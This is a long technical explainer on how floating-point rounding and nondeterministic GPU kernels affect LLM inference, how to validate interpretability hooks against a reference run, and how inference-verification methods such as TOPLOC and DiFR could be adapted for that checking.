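Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable result. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests in SGLang. When one of them needed a repeatable result, the speed fell to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, reached 911 in the same test.

LLM-42 generates text with the standard kernels and then checks it in small groups of tokens. Suppose the last verified token is "The" and the model continues with "cat", "sat" and "on". The checking pass processes all four tokens together and predicts the next token after each. If it predicts "cat", "sat", "on" and "a", LLM-42 keeps the three generated tokens and adds "a". If it predicts "slept" after "cat", LLM-42 keeps "cat", discards "sat" and "on", adds "slept" and resumes generating from there.

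The check is repeatable because it always processes the same number of tokens, padding the group if necessary, so its kernels add numbers in the same order each time. LLM-42 also replaces the fast pass's KV cache entries with the check's, so that differences in the cache don't carry over to later tokens.

Longer groups make the check more efficient but waste more work after a mismatch. In one test, LLM-42 recomputed 6.8% of tokens with groups of 32 and 46% with groups of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short groups from several requests in the same pass. When every request required determinism, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other.

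A hook on LLM-42's fast pass would record activations that vary from run to run even when the final text doesn't, because rounding in that pass still differs between runs. It would also record activations for tokens that LLM-42 later discards. A hook on the checking pass would record repeatable values, provided the researcher keeps only the accepted positions.

### Using fp32 to make differences rare

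Running the whole model in fp32 makes the differences caused by the order of addition much smaller, although the order can still vary. Yuan and colleagues estimate that it takes about twice the memory and time of bf16. To use less memory, they designed LayerCast, which stores the weights of the model's matrix multiplications in bf16 and converts each matrix to fp32 just before using it. All the arithmetic is still in fp32, but only one matrix has to be held in fp32 at a time.

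LayerCast used 34% less memory than full fp32. Across Yuan and colleagues' 12 hardware settings, fewer than 3.4% of its outputs diverged.

Greater precision can't reduce that figure to exactly zero, because some pairs of logits are extremely close. *Accelerating the Mitigation* measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions. For small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below x was about ρx, where ρ was between 0.06 and 0.17. If a change of GPU moves the gap by Δ, the chance that it changes the chosen token is therefore roughly

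p ≈ ½ρ|Δ|

The factor of ½ is there because only a shift in one direction can reverse the order.

With ρ = 0.1, bf16's median shift of 0.063 gives a 0.3% chance of divergence per token, which compounds to 96% over 1,000 tokens. LayerCast's median shift between A100 and L40S GPUs was 0.000018, which gives about 0.09% over 1,000 tokens. The researchers' fuller version of this calculation typically predicted about 1.5 times the divergence they measured. Under this rule, reducing the error tenfold makes divergence about ten times rarer, but no level of precision eliminates it.

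Researchers who choose fp32 also need to check that they are getting it. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, matrix multiplications labelled fp32 may use TF32, a format that rounds the inputs to ten mantissa bits. In the same preprint's tests, kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs, used TF32 by default even after the researchers had switched it off in PyTorch. The error was more than 100 times as large as with true fp32. Requesting full precision in each Triton multiplication fixed the problem.

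### The same result on different GPUs

Batch-invariant bf16 kernels don't generally give matching results across GPU types because different generations of tensor cores use different arithmetic. *Accelerating the Mitigation*, a September 2026 preprint, presents ReproFuse, which avoids tensor cores in the model's matrix multiplications. It reads weights in bf16, converts them to fp32 inside the kernel and uses the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow a common standard.

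ReproFuse also fixes how it divides the work by using the same kernel settings everywhere. Many programs instead try several settings and keep the fastest, which can differ between GPUs and even between repeated trials on one GPU. ReproFuse still splits long sums for speed, but the split depends only on the length of the sum, and the kernel always combines the pieces in the same order.

Seven test multiplications gave identical bits on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, but with LayerCast none of the seven matched on all three. The researchers also generated answers with three language models on four benchmarks, and counted a problem as diverged if the answer text differed between any two GPU types.

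| Method | Problems that diverged, by model and benchmark |
|---|---|
| bf16 | 31% to 100% |
| LayerCast | 0% to 0.51% |
| ReproFuse | 0% to 0.08% |

The 0.08% was a single problem. ReproFuse doesn't replace the attention kernel, which gave a slightly different result in the first layer on the H100. That difference later changed one nearly tied token.

The logits didn't always match even where the text did. The A100 and the L40S gave exactly the same gap between the top two logits at 98.4% of positions. The H100 matched the other two at only 9.6%, though the differences were tiny. All the GPUs ran the same versions of PyTorch and the other main libraries, so the result doesn't show that ReproFuse's results would still match after a software update.

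The table compares the methods, assuming that the forward pass already repeats when the batches are the same.

| Method | Any batch size | Other GPU types | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's deterministic mode | No | No | No figure |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Exact in supported setups | No | 24% to 62% more time |
| LLM-42 | Exact for the final text and cache | No | Checking, plus up to 11% of tokens recomputed |
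| Full fp32 | Nearly always the same text | Nearly always the same text | About twice bf16's memory and time |
| LayerCast | Nearly always the same text | Nearly always the same text | 34% less memory than fp32 |
| ReproFuse | Exact matrix multiplications for 1 to 64 decode requests | Exact matrix multiplications | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

For most interpretability work on one type of GPU, batch-invariant kernels are the best choice because they make the activations repeatable as well as the text. ReproFuse is more useful when several laboratories need to reproduce the same text on different hardware.

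### When a repeatable run is misleading

Agreement between repeated runs is not evidence that a tool reads the intended value. If a hook meant for the residual stream is placed on the MLP output, it will always return the wrong vector, and with batch-invariant kernels that vector will be bit-for-bit identical across runs.

A deterministic run can also be a poor guide to a deployed system that isn't deterministic. If the deployed system gives 80 different replies to the Feynman prompt, a deterministic run gives only one, which may not be a common one. That reply may not even be among the 80, because batch-invariant kernels do different arithmetic from the standard ones. For example, vLLM's batch-invariant mode turns off `torch.compile` for some models on recent GPUs.

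For a claim about deployed behaviour, it is better to sample several configurations that the deployment uses, including its precision and kernels. Yuan and colleagues' 12 settings are a reasonable example to follow. A researcher might test whether patching an activation changes the model's answer in each setting. An effect that appears in all 12 is much less likely to depend on rounding than one that appears in seven, even if the seven include the setting the researcher would have chosen.

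A grid of 12 settings will still miss rare behaviour. If a continuation appears in 0.8% of runs, as "New York City" did, a researcher needs about 370 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The runs need to vary as real traffic does, so the researcher could, for example, send the prompt to a busy copy of the server at different times. The researcher should also weight each setting's results by the share of requests it handles, so that a setting that handles 1% counts less than one that handles half.

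Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs when computing resources allow, and reporting the average accuracy and answer length with error bars. Those error bars include variation from both sampling and rounding. To separate the two, a researcher can rerun the same seeds with batch-invariant kernels at different batch sizes. Variation between seeds then comes from sampling, and the extra variation under the standard kernels comes from rounding.

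## Testing an instrumented run against the original model

An instrumented run can give the same results every time and still use the wrong arithmetic or read the wrong vector. To find these faults, researchers have to compare it with the reference run. If they add one change at a time, each failure has only a few possible causes.

### The test procedure

| Step | Faults it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the reference run's settings and token numbers, and give both runs the same token numbers | Different templates, start markers or padding |
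| 2. Repeat the reference run with no tool attached | Ordinary variation that would later look like an effect of the tool |
| 3. Attach hooks that do nothing and compare the logits | Wrong model code, accidental return values, a change of kernels |
| 4. Compare activations layer by layer | A hook on the wrong vector, errors that fade before the logits |
| 5. Alter a value and confirm that the output changes | A hook that never fires, or that edits a copy the model doesn't use |
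| 6. Write a value back unchanged and confirm that the output stays the same | Lost digits or misplaced rows on the way back into the model |
| 7. Repeat at the precision, batch size and length of the real experiment | Overflow, extra rounding between operations, mixed-up requests, a missing attention window |

Faults are easiest to see under simple conditions. TransformerLens recommends starting with a one-token prompt in fp32, with eager attention and unprocessed weights, then moving to five or ten tokens and then to longer prompts.

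Step 2 measures the noise floor, and a single repeat may not be enough. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on proving that a model's output came from the claimed computation, reports ten sets of three runs on a GPU. In three sets, at least one repeat differed from the first run. In the other seven, all three outputs matched token for token, so someone who ran only one of those sets could wrongly conclude that the model always repeats exactly. The repeats should also vary whatever varies in the real reference run, such as the batch size.

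If the tool has its own copy of the model's code, it helps to compare its logits with the original model's once before attaching any hooks. Otherwise a mistake in the code can look like an effect of the hooks. A compiler may remove an empty hook, so step 3 needs a second comparison with recording switched on.

A hook that reads the wrong vector leaves the logits unchanged, so step 3 can't detect it. Step 4 compares each recorded vector with the original model's value at the same point. If the original model's values come from Hugging Face's list of hidden states, as in TransformerLens' guide, a correct tool will look wrong at the last layer of Llama or GPT-2, because the list holds the normalised vector there.

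In step 5, some alterations have no effect even when the hook works. Adding 1 to every coordinate of GPT-2's residual stream doesn't change the output, because every later layer normalisation subtracts the mean. Doubling the vector after the last layer changes almost nothing, because the final normalisation rescales it. In bf16, adding 0.1 to a value of 100 rounds back to 100.

Patching in activations from another prompt is a better test because the researcher knows what the result should be. If two prompts have the same number of tokens, replacing the first prompt's residual stream after layer 12 with the second's, at every position, should produce the second prompt's logits, since the later layers of a standard transformer receive no other information about the text. A hook that patched only the MLP's output would also change the logits, but to the wrong values.

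Step 6 tests whether the tool can write activations back into the model unchanged. Copying a number involves no arithmetic, so the output should match the reference run's bit for bit, provided the reference run repeats exactly and no compiler is involved. The test can fail if the model runs in fp32 but the tool stores activations in bf16 to save space, because a value of 1.003 is then written back as 1.0.

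### What each measure misses

Let u be a vector from the reference run and v the corresponding vector from the instrumented run. The last three measures in the table compare the model's predictions, or decisions based on its activations, instead of individual vectors. They are meaningful only if both runs process the same tokens.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum difference | Largest absolute value of uᵢ − vᵢ | Whether the difference is large for values of that size |
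| Relative difference | Length of u − v divided by length of u | Errors in small coordinates when a few others are huge |
| Cosine similarity | u·v divided by the product of the two lengths | Errors of scale |
| KL divergence | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the next-token probabilities | Errors that don't reach the output, or that shift all logits equally |
| Top-token agreement | Share of positions with the same highest-scoring token | Changes smaller than the gap between the top two |
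| Verdict agreement | Share of examples on which a probe gives the same answer | Changes that matter only to other decisions |

If a rewrite of Gemma omits the step that multiplies the embeddings by 48, their cosine similarity with the correct embeddings is still exactly 1. Relative difference reveals that mistake but can miss errors in small coordinates. For example, if u is (1000, 1, 1, 1) and v is (1000, −1, −1, −1), the relative difference is only 0.35%, although three of the four coordinates have the wrong sign. In many transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream are much larger than the rest, so the comparison is worth repeating after dividing each coordinate by its typical size.

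Top-token agreement can be high even when something is badly wrong. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) study how to check that a company hosting a model runs the version it advertises. They generated text with one copy of a model, replayed it through another, and counted how often both picked the same token under the same random seed. Correct setups mostly agreed on 97% or more of tokens. Copies with 4-bit weights agreed with the 16-bit original on 92% to 93%. Even with the wrong seed, agreement was 76% to 85%, because many positions have only one likely token.

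Verdict agreement measures what matters most for a monitor, but it needs many examples. If none of 300 verdicts changes, the true rate of change could still be 1%, since a rate that high would produce no changes about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A test of that size would probably miss Khatri's rate of one change in 1,300 on identical text.

Averages can also hide rare faults. In one test by Karvonen and colleagues, a simulated bug made the sampler choose randomly between the top two tokens 1% of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score could not reliably distinguish the buggy sampler from normal variation, but a score based only on the most extreme 0.01% of deviations separated the two perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A comparison should therefore report the largest differences as well as the mean.

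### How large a difference is acceptable

TransformerLens' guide gives limits for the maximum difference between its bridge and Hugging Face's code in a single forward pass:

| Setting | Usual difference |
|---|---|
| fp32, eager attention | Below 0.00005; suspicious from 0.0001 |
| fp32, PyTorch's built-in attention function | Below 0.0005 |
| bf16, eager attention | Below 0.01 |

These limits come from experience with that project. The bridge runs Hugging Face's own code, so it should stay closer to the original model than a separate implementation would.

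Absolute limits are too strict when the values are large. Between 512 and 1,024, neighbouring fp32 numbers are 0.00006 apart, so a single rounding step exceeds a limit of 0.00005. For bf16 logits between 8 and 16, one step is 0.0625, about six times the guide's limit of 0.01. Lorup compared two correct ways of processing the same tokens in bf16 and found that the largest logit difference had a median of 0.44. For small values, absolute limits are too lenient. If a typical embedding entry is 0.02, a limit of 0.01 would accept an error half as large as the entry.

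A safer rule is to compare how far the instrumented run is from the reference with the noise floor. Suppose a researcher runs the reference 20 times, picks one run as the baseline, and measures how far the other 19 are from it. An instrumented run with no faults would have about a one-in-20 chance of being further from the baseline than all 19. If the reference repeats exactly, the noise floor is zero, and any difference needs an explanation.

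Another option is to compare both runs with a more precise one. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing model hosts, treats an idealised full-precision run as correct and measures how far the observed run is from it. Suppose the original model's activations in bf16 differ by 1% from those of an fp32 run on the same tokens. If the instrumented bf16 run differs from the fp32 run by 1.1%, ordinary rounding is a plausible explanation, but a 4% difference probably means there is another fault.

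### The fp64 test

Repeating both runs in 64-bit arithmetic (fp64) separates rounding from coding errors. Fp64 has 29 more mantissa bits than fp32, so it shrinks rounding errors by a factor of 2²⁹, or about 540 million. If two programs' logits differ by 0.003 in fp32 because of rounding, they should differ by around 6 × 10⁻¹² in fp64. If one program uses the wrong constant, the difference will still be about 0.003.

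The test can give a false alarm if part of the model runs in lower precision even when fp64 is requested. Hugging Face's Llama code converts activations to fp32 inside its normalisation, whatever their original format, so a rewrite that keeps them in fp64 will differ from it by about as much as fp32 rounding would cause. Processing the weights in bf16 before converting them to fp64 also leaves a difference that looks like a bug, because the conversion doesn't undo the bf16 rounding.

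Passing the fp64 test shows that the two programs use the same formulas. It gives little evidence about the deployed kernels, since fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention don't support fp64. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model alone take about 64 GB in fp64, but a smaller model with the same architecture can often be tested instead, provided its configuration uses the same options.

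### An invented example of finding a wrong epsilon

Suppose a researcher wraps a 32-layer model that uses RMSNorm. On a one-token prompt in fp32, the wrapped model's logits differ from the original's by at most 0.02. The maximum difference is still 0.02 in fp64, so the cause is a coding error rather than rounding.

The embeddings match, but the residual streams after layer 16 don't, so there must be a fault in the first 16 layers. The researcher then compares the streams after layers 8, 4, 2 and 1 and finds a difference each time, so five comparisons in total narrow the search to the first layer. With enough memory, recording every layer in one pass would give the same answer.

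| Point in the first layer | Relative difference |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 |
| Output of the first normalisation | 1.1% |
| Queries, keys and values | 1.1% |
| Attention output | 1.1% |

The normalisation receives the right input, but every coordinate of its output is too small by the same factor. This suggests a fault in the division, because an error in the learned scale would usually affect some coordinates more than others.

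Ignoring the learned scale, RMSNorm computes x / √(s + ε), where s is the mean of x² and ε is epsilon. In this example s is 0.0004, the configuration gives ε as 0.000001, and the original's output is 1.01116 times the instrumented copy's. If the copy uses ε′, then

√((s + ε′) / (s + ε)) = 1.01116

ε′ = 1.01116² × 0.000401 − 0.0004 ≈ 0.00001

The copy's epsilon is ten times too large. The researcher finds in the code that the adapter looked for a setting called `eps`, but Llama's code calls it `variance_epsilon`, as TransformerLens notes. The adapter therefore used its own default.

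The relative error is roughly (ε′ − ε) / 2s, so it is largest where the activations are smallest, often just after the embedding. In a later layer with s = 1, the same wrong epsilon would change the normalisation's output by only 0.00045%, which a test of that component alone could easily miss.

After correcting the setting, the researcher should rerun the whole comparison, because a large fault can hide a smaller one. If a mismatch appears only after weight processing, the forward pass is probably fine, and TransformerLens recommends switching each weight edit on and off to find the one responsible.

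### Tests that existing tools and papers use

When nnterp loads a model, it checks shapes, attention weights and interventions. It also checks that skipping layers "preserve[s] causality", a phrase the paper doesn't define. Users can run the full test suite on their own models with `python -m nnterp run_tests`. Dumas calls these only sanity checks. The GPT-2 forum user's mistake, hooking the MLP's output instead of the residual stream, could pass all the relevant ones, because the MLP's output has the right shape and altering it changes the model's output.

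TransformerLens' `verify_models` tool compares the forward pass with Hugging Face's, checks that hooks fire and gradients flow, and tests weight processing and text generation separately. This helps locate a fault. If only text generation fails, for example, the guide suggests checking the tokeniser's settings first.

In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) describe a library for explaining language models, which they test on more than 15 architectures and on models they built by hand. A hand-built model is useful because its designer knows the right explanation in advance. If the model's output depends only on the third token, for instance, a tool that gives weight to the second token is wrong.

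Poupart reproduced the introductory examples of several other libraries in TDHook and checked that the results were consistent. The exception was TransformerLens' caching example, which couldn't be reproduced exactly because TransformerLens changes the model. Poupart also reports that tests run 95% of TDHook's code, compared with 75% of TransformerLens'. These figures don't measure how much of the code the tests prove correct.

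Few papers publish the checks they ran on their instruments. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, are an exception. They study whether irrelevant details in physics problems change a model's confidence, and whether a probe can predict this from its activations. Their appendix includes a table of tests that each model had to pass before the experiments:

| Model | Tool | Change in logit after patching | Tests passed |
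|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TransformerLens | 30.55 | Extraction, patching, determinism |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | TransformerLens | 25.72 | Extraction, patching, determinism |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Direct hooks | Not applicable | Log-probability, determinism |

The large logit changes show that the patches affected the output, but not that they were applied in the intended place. The table also gives no tolerances and no comparison with the original model's logits.

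The DeepSeek row conflicts with the main text, which says that Mishra and colleagues validated extraction, patching and determinism for each model. They later report that removing attention heads from DeepSeek had no reliable effect. Without a patching test, that result is hard to interpret, because a hook on the wrong heads could also produce it. They also disclose that DeepSeek did not produce its usual reasoning markers on the validation prompt, so they never confirmed their assumption about where its reasoning appears.

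### What inference verification could add

Methods for checking model hosts deal with much the same problem as comparing an instrumented run with the original. A host generates text on one system, and a verifier replays it on another and has to decide whether the differences come only from rounding. The methods' designers didn't test them as checks on interpretability tools, but researchers could adapt them.

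In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host saves a fingerprint of the final hidden state once every 32 tokens. The fingerprint uses 258 bytes to encode the positions and values of the 128 largest entries, whereas the full vectors for 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B take 262 KB. The verifier replays the text in one pass and compares the exponents and mantissas of those entries.

The check uses the largest entries because rounding affects them less. At the 2,048th generated token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest entries, but only 91.5% of all 4,096. With bf16, the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much. Across different GPUs and attention kernels, with the model and prompt unchanged, at most 28 exponents differed, compared with at least 67 when the researchers changed the system prompt.

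TOPLOC made no errors in these experiments, but it raised no false alarms partly because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after examining the honest runs. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence of its accuracy. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports using TOPLOC in practice to check text from untrusted computers during reinforcement learning.

The method is less sensitive to smaller changes. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and bf16 inference. Text generated in fp32 also passes the bf16 check, but text generated in bf16 fails the fp32 check. A researcher looking for a difference in precision should therefore run the check in the more precise format.

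Activation-DiFR, one of two alternatives that Karvonen and colleagues offer, multiplies each activation vector by a random matrix that both sides share. This can reduce 4,096 numbers to 32 while roughly preserving the distances between vectors. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. A researcher could save these shorter vectors at the layer under study during live generation, then use them to check a later replay.

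Token-DiFR needs only the generated text and the sampling seed. Like SGLang in deterministic mode, vLLM samples by adding noise to the logits and picking the token with the highest total, so a verifier with the same seed can add the same noise. Suppose two tokens have logits of 5.0 and 4.6, and the noise is 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 5.1 and 5.5, so vLLM picks the second token. Rounding differences in the replay might change the totals to 5.12 and 5.48, but the verifier still picks the second token. The score for a token is the verifier's highest total minus its total for the token in the text, which is zero here. This score can be used to check sampled text, where comparing only the token with the highest logit isn't enough.

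The next table gives the 99th percentile of this score when the verifier used vLLM on one H200 GPU with bf16 weights.

| System that generated the text | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, one H200 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| vLLM, one A100 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Hugging Face, one H200 | 0.00 | 2.26 |
| vLLM with an 8-bit KV cache | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| vLLM with 4-bit weights | 1.36 | 1.35 |

By this measure, Hugging Face and vLLM were almost interchangeable for the dense 8B model, but for the mixture-of-experts model, switching to Hugging Face produced larger deviations than reducing the weights to 4 bits. Someone who generates text with that model in vLLM and studies it in Hugging Face's code could be studying a noticeably different computation.

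Karvonen and colleagues excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main noise estimate for this model, which makes sense if the aim is to detect changes as large as those caused by an 8-bit cache. Setting a noise floor involves deciding which systems count as equivalent. An interpretability paper should explain that choice, because a floor that includes every available system could hide a real fault.

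A high score doesn't show what caused it. When Karvonen and colleagues tested five public hosts of Llama-3.1-8B, two of the higher-scoring hosts used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A low score doesn't rule out an error, because the activation fingerprints will also match if a researcher puts the same misplaced hook in both runs. Matching activations show only that the model computes those values when given the text, not that it wrote the text.

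### What a paper should report

*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that numerical deviations can reveal a model's inference system from its text responses alone. A paper that names only the model therefore leaves out information readers need. Mishra and colleagues set a useful precedent by releasing a registry of each model's hook software and a lock file that fixes their software versions.

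| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact revision, quantisation method and any weight processing |
| Software | Versions of the framework, model library, serving engine and recording tool; attention code; compiler and CUDA graph settings |
| Hardware | GPU type and number, and how the model is split between GPUs |
| Precision | Formats of the weights, arithmetic, KV cache and saved activations; whether TF32 or batch-invariant kernels are on |
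| Text | Token numbers, including templates and special markers; padding; decoding settings and seeds |
| Processing | Batch sizes; live recording or replay; one pass or token by token; prefix caching |
| Hooks | Full module path, input or output, token positions, firing order and other active hooks |
| Tests | Noise floor and how it was measured; comparison measures and tolerances; number of examples; results of each step, including failures |

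## When two tools give different accounts of the same model

Suppose two researchers study how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, continues "The war lasted from 1754 to 17". A sensible continuation is a number above 54. One researcher uses HookedTransformer with the logit lens and finds that such numbers become the most likely continuations after layer 10. The other uses Hugging Face's code with the tuned lens and finds that this happens after layer 8. The prompt comes from the tuned-lens tutorial *Combing the Tuned Lens and the Transformer Lens*, but the researchers and their results are invented.

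Four comparisons, made in order, show where the two accounts separate.

| Step | What to compare | Likely cause if this is the first mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token numbers | Start marker, chat template or padding |
| 2 | Logits of the unaltered run | Model code, weights, precision, kernels, or a tool that changes the run |
| 3 | Activations | Hook position or weight processing |
| 4 | Results of the analysis | Choice of lens, ablation, metric or random seed |

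It helps to compare logits before activations because the model computes logits last, so one comparison covers the whole forward pass. If the logits match, both tools almost certainly ran the same computation, and any mismatch in the activations comes from where or how the tools read them. If the logits differ, comparing the activations layer by layer shows where the difference starts.

In the example, HookedTransformer adds a beginning-of-sequence marker and processes nine tokens, while Hugging Face's code processes eight. When the researchers pass the same nine token IDs to both, the lenses still give layers 10 and 8.

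The logits don't match yet, but at each position they differ by the same amount for every vocabulary item, because HookedTransformer has centred the output matrix. After the researchers subtract each position's average logit, the remaining differences are below 0.0001 in fp32. Differences that small could come from the attention code, since *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that eager and fused attention agree to within 0.0001 in every logit in fp32, though not in bf16.

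The residual streams also differ until the researchers subtract each vector's mean, so centring explains that mismatch too. Centring could still affect the tuned lens, which multiplies the vector by a learned matrix before normalising it. The matrix can turn the vector's mean into differences between coordinates, which normalisation doesn't remove. The tutorial switches off layer-norm folding, because the tuned lens applies the final normalisation itself, but leaves centring on. A lens trained on raw activations may therefore give slightly different predictions on the tutorial's centred ones. When the researchers reload HookedTransformer with raw weights, the streams match.

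Finally, they run both lenses on both sets of saved activations.

| Activations from | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| HookedTransformer | Layer 10 | Layer 8 |
| Hugging Face's code | Layer 10 | Layer 8 |

The two accounts differ because of the lens, not the program, so both tools may be working correctly. In a patching study, the researchers would also repeat steps 2 and 3 on the patched run, since two tools can give the same results on the unaltered run and still apply the patch in different places.

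### How rounding creates or hides a causal effect

A patching effect is the difference between two runs, so it can be as small as a rounding step even when the logits are large. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) gives the distance between neighbouring bf16 numbers near x as 2^(e−7), where e is log₂|x| rounded down. For logits between 16 and 32, e is 4 and the distance is 0.125, so every stored logit in that range is a multiple of 0.125, and so is the difference between any two of them.

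Suppose patching a head raises the correct answer's logit by 0.03 on two prompts.

| Exact logit before | Exact logit after | Stored before | Stored after | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.01 | 20.04 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20.05 | 20.08 | 20 | 20.125 | 0.125 |

Rounding hides the effect on the first prompt and makes it about four times too large on the second.

Averaging over different prompts helps because their logits fall at different points between rounding steps. An effect of 0.03 should cross a rounding boundary on about 0.03/0.125 = 24% of prompts. It appears as 0.125 on those prompts and as 0 on the rest, which averages to 0.03. With 100 prompts, the standard error from this rounding is about 0.005. With 10 prompts, it is 0.017, more than half the effect.

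Averaging repeated runs does nothing if every run uses the same prompt in the same batch, because a deterministic run returns the same rounded value each time. Changing the batch size between runs should help, since Khatri found that each batch size produces different rounding noise with no consistent direction. But the noise can be large, and in that study a typical activation entry moved by two to four rounding steps.

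Computing the final matrix multiplication and storing its result in fp32 removes the 0.125 steps in the logits. Converting bf16 logits to fp32 afterwards doesn't remove the steps, because the logits have already been rounded. Neither change affects rounding earlier in the model, where a small patch can vanish when the model adds it to a large residual stream. Running the whole model in fp32 greatly reduces both the earlier rounding and the loss of small patches.

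Rounding steps can be visible in published data. In a worked example by Mishra and colleagues, the log-probabilities lie between −32 and −56 and match multiples of 1/32, the spacing of fp16 numbers of that size. The largest effect, 10.03, equals 321 of those steps, so rounding hardly affects it. Rounding could matter for a problem whose effect is very close to their cutoff of 0.5.

A noise floor measured by repeating unpatched runs at one batch size can be far too low. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) used Qwen3-4B in bf16 to score the answer options of multiple-choice questions. Repeating a run at the same batch size changed nothing, but switching from single questions to batches of eight changed the scores by a median of 0.25 and by as much as 1.75. With that much noise, a researcher who runs the original prompt alone and the patched versions in a batch could not detect an effect of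 0.03 on a single prompt. The paper treats a change of up to three questions in the total score as noise, which suits comparisons of accuracy. That threshold is too low for claims about individual questions, since up to six of 225 answers changed.

Using the same batch shape for the original and patched runs removes the batch effect. Two unpatched runs may then match exactly, but the measured effect of a patch can still include rounding noise. Any patch changes the numbers that later layers round, so even a patch with no real effect can move a logit by one rounding step or more. A patch about the size of a rounding error is therefore a better control than a second unpatched run.

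*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) uses a check of this kind. The check shifts the stored activations by half a rounding step, calculates in fp64 how far the result would shift, and marks a layer as uninterpretable if its measured result is smaller than that shift.

Zhu studies model merging, in which a researcher fine-tunes a model separately for two tasks and adds both weight changes to the original. The quantity of interest is how much interference each layer creates between the two changes:

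interference = merged model − task A only − task B only + original model

In bf16, the summary score for interference was between 0.0101 and 0.0116 in every condition, so it looked like a universal constant. When Zhu repeated the calculation in fp32, the interference shrank to 14–23% of its bf16 size, and the scores ranged from 0.0012 to 0.0040. Rounding in bf16 had created most of the apparent interference and hidden how much it really varied between conditions.

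Zhu argues that paired comparisons remain valid because the rounding noise is the same in every condition and cancels. That can work for signed effects, but it works badly for vector lengths. When the noise is unrelated to the effect, the measured length is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. If the noise has length 10 and two real effects have lengths 1 and 4, the measured lengths are about 10.05 and 10.77, which differ by 0.72 instead of 3. Zhu's own figures show this compression, with a ratio between task pairs of 1.8 to 1.9 in fp32 and only 1.02 to 1.15 in bf16.

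Large logits make rounding worse even when the model's probabilities are ordinary. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) explains that the softmax depends on the differences between logits, while rounding error depends on the size of the logits themselves. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%. Adding 1,000 to both leaves the exact probabilities unchanged, but bf16 values near 1,000 are 4 apart, so 1,001 rounds to 1,000 and both probabilities become 50%.

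Two tools can agree on an output that rounding has made inaccurate. Pythia-70M, a small research model, has logits near 1,000. According to *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026), running it in bf16 raised its average loss from 4.55 to 6.68, and an equivalent rewrite of the model had the same problem.

### What precision does to circuits and features

Few studies have measured how precision changes researchers' explanations of a model, and there seem to be no published comparisons of circuits or attribution scores across GPU types. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) calls the use of interpretability tools on quantised models "preliminary".

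A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. A standard example is the GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, which completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Automated circuit discovery patches one connection at a time and discards it if the output barely changes.

*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this procedure at different precisions and scored how reliably it ranked connections in the known circuit above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.98 with GPT-2 in 32 bits and 0.53 with all weights and activations in 8 bits.

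Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. Changes below the 8-bit format's smallest step become zero, and small changes disappear when the model adds them to larger numbers, because the format has only three mantissa bits. Keeping the head under test in fp32 and the other heads in 8 bits restored the score to 0.96. This suggests that the failure came mainly from rounding away the effect. However, they also raised the components outside attention to bf16, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the head's precision. It also doesn't show how much bf16 alone changes a circuit.

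In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoder features survive a change in the precision of the model's weights, keeping the autoencoder and the text the same. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activations before and after the change had a correlation above 0.9. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

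| Bits per weight, Gemma-2-2B | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text better than the original, but nearly a fifth of its features failed the test. At 6 bits, every feature still had a correlation of at least 0.5, so rounding had degraded the features without destroying them. Of the quarter of features with the highest peak activations, 92% survived at 6 bits, compared with only 5% of the quarter with the lowest.

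Duan used simple rounding, and the more careful quantisation methods common in deployment may preserve more features. Because the test measures what the autoencoder reads, a failed feature doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the information behind it.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens on the same activations

The two lenses start from the same activation h and use the same unembedding matrix W:

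logit lens = norm(h)W

tuned lens = norm(Ah + b)W

Only the learned matrix A and vector b differ. They are trained to make the predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones.

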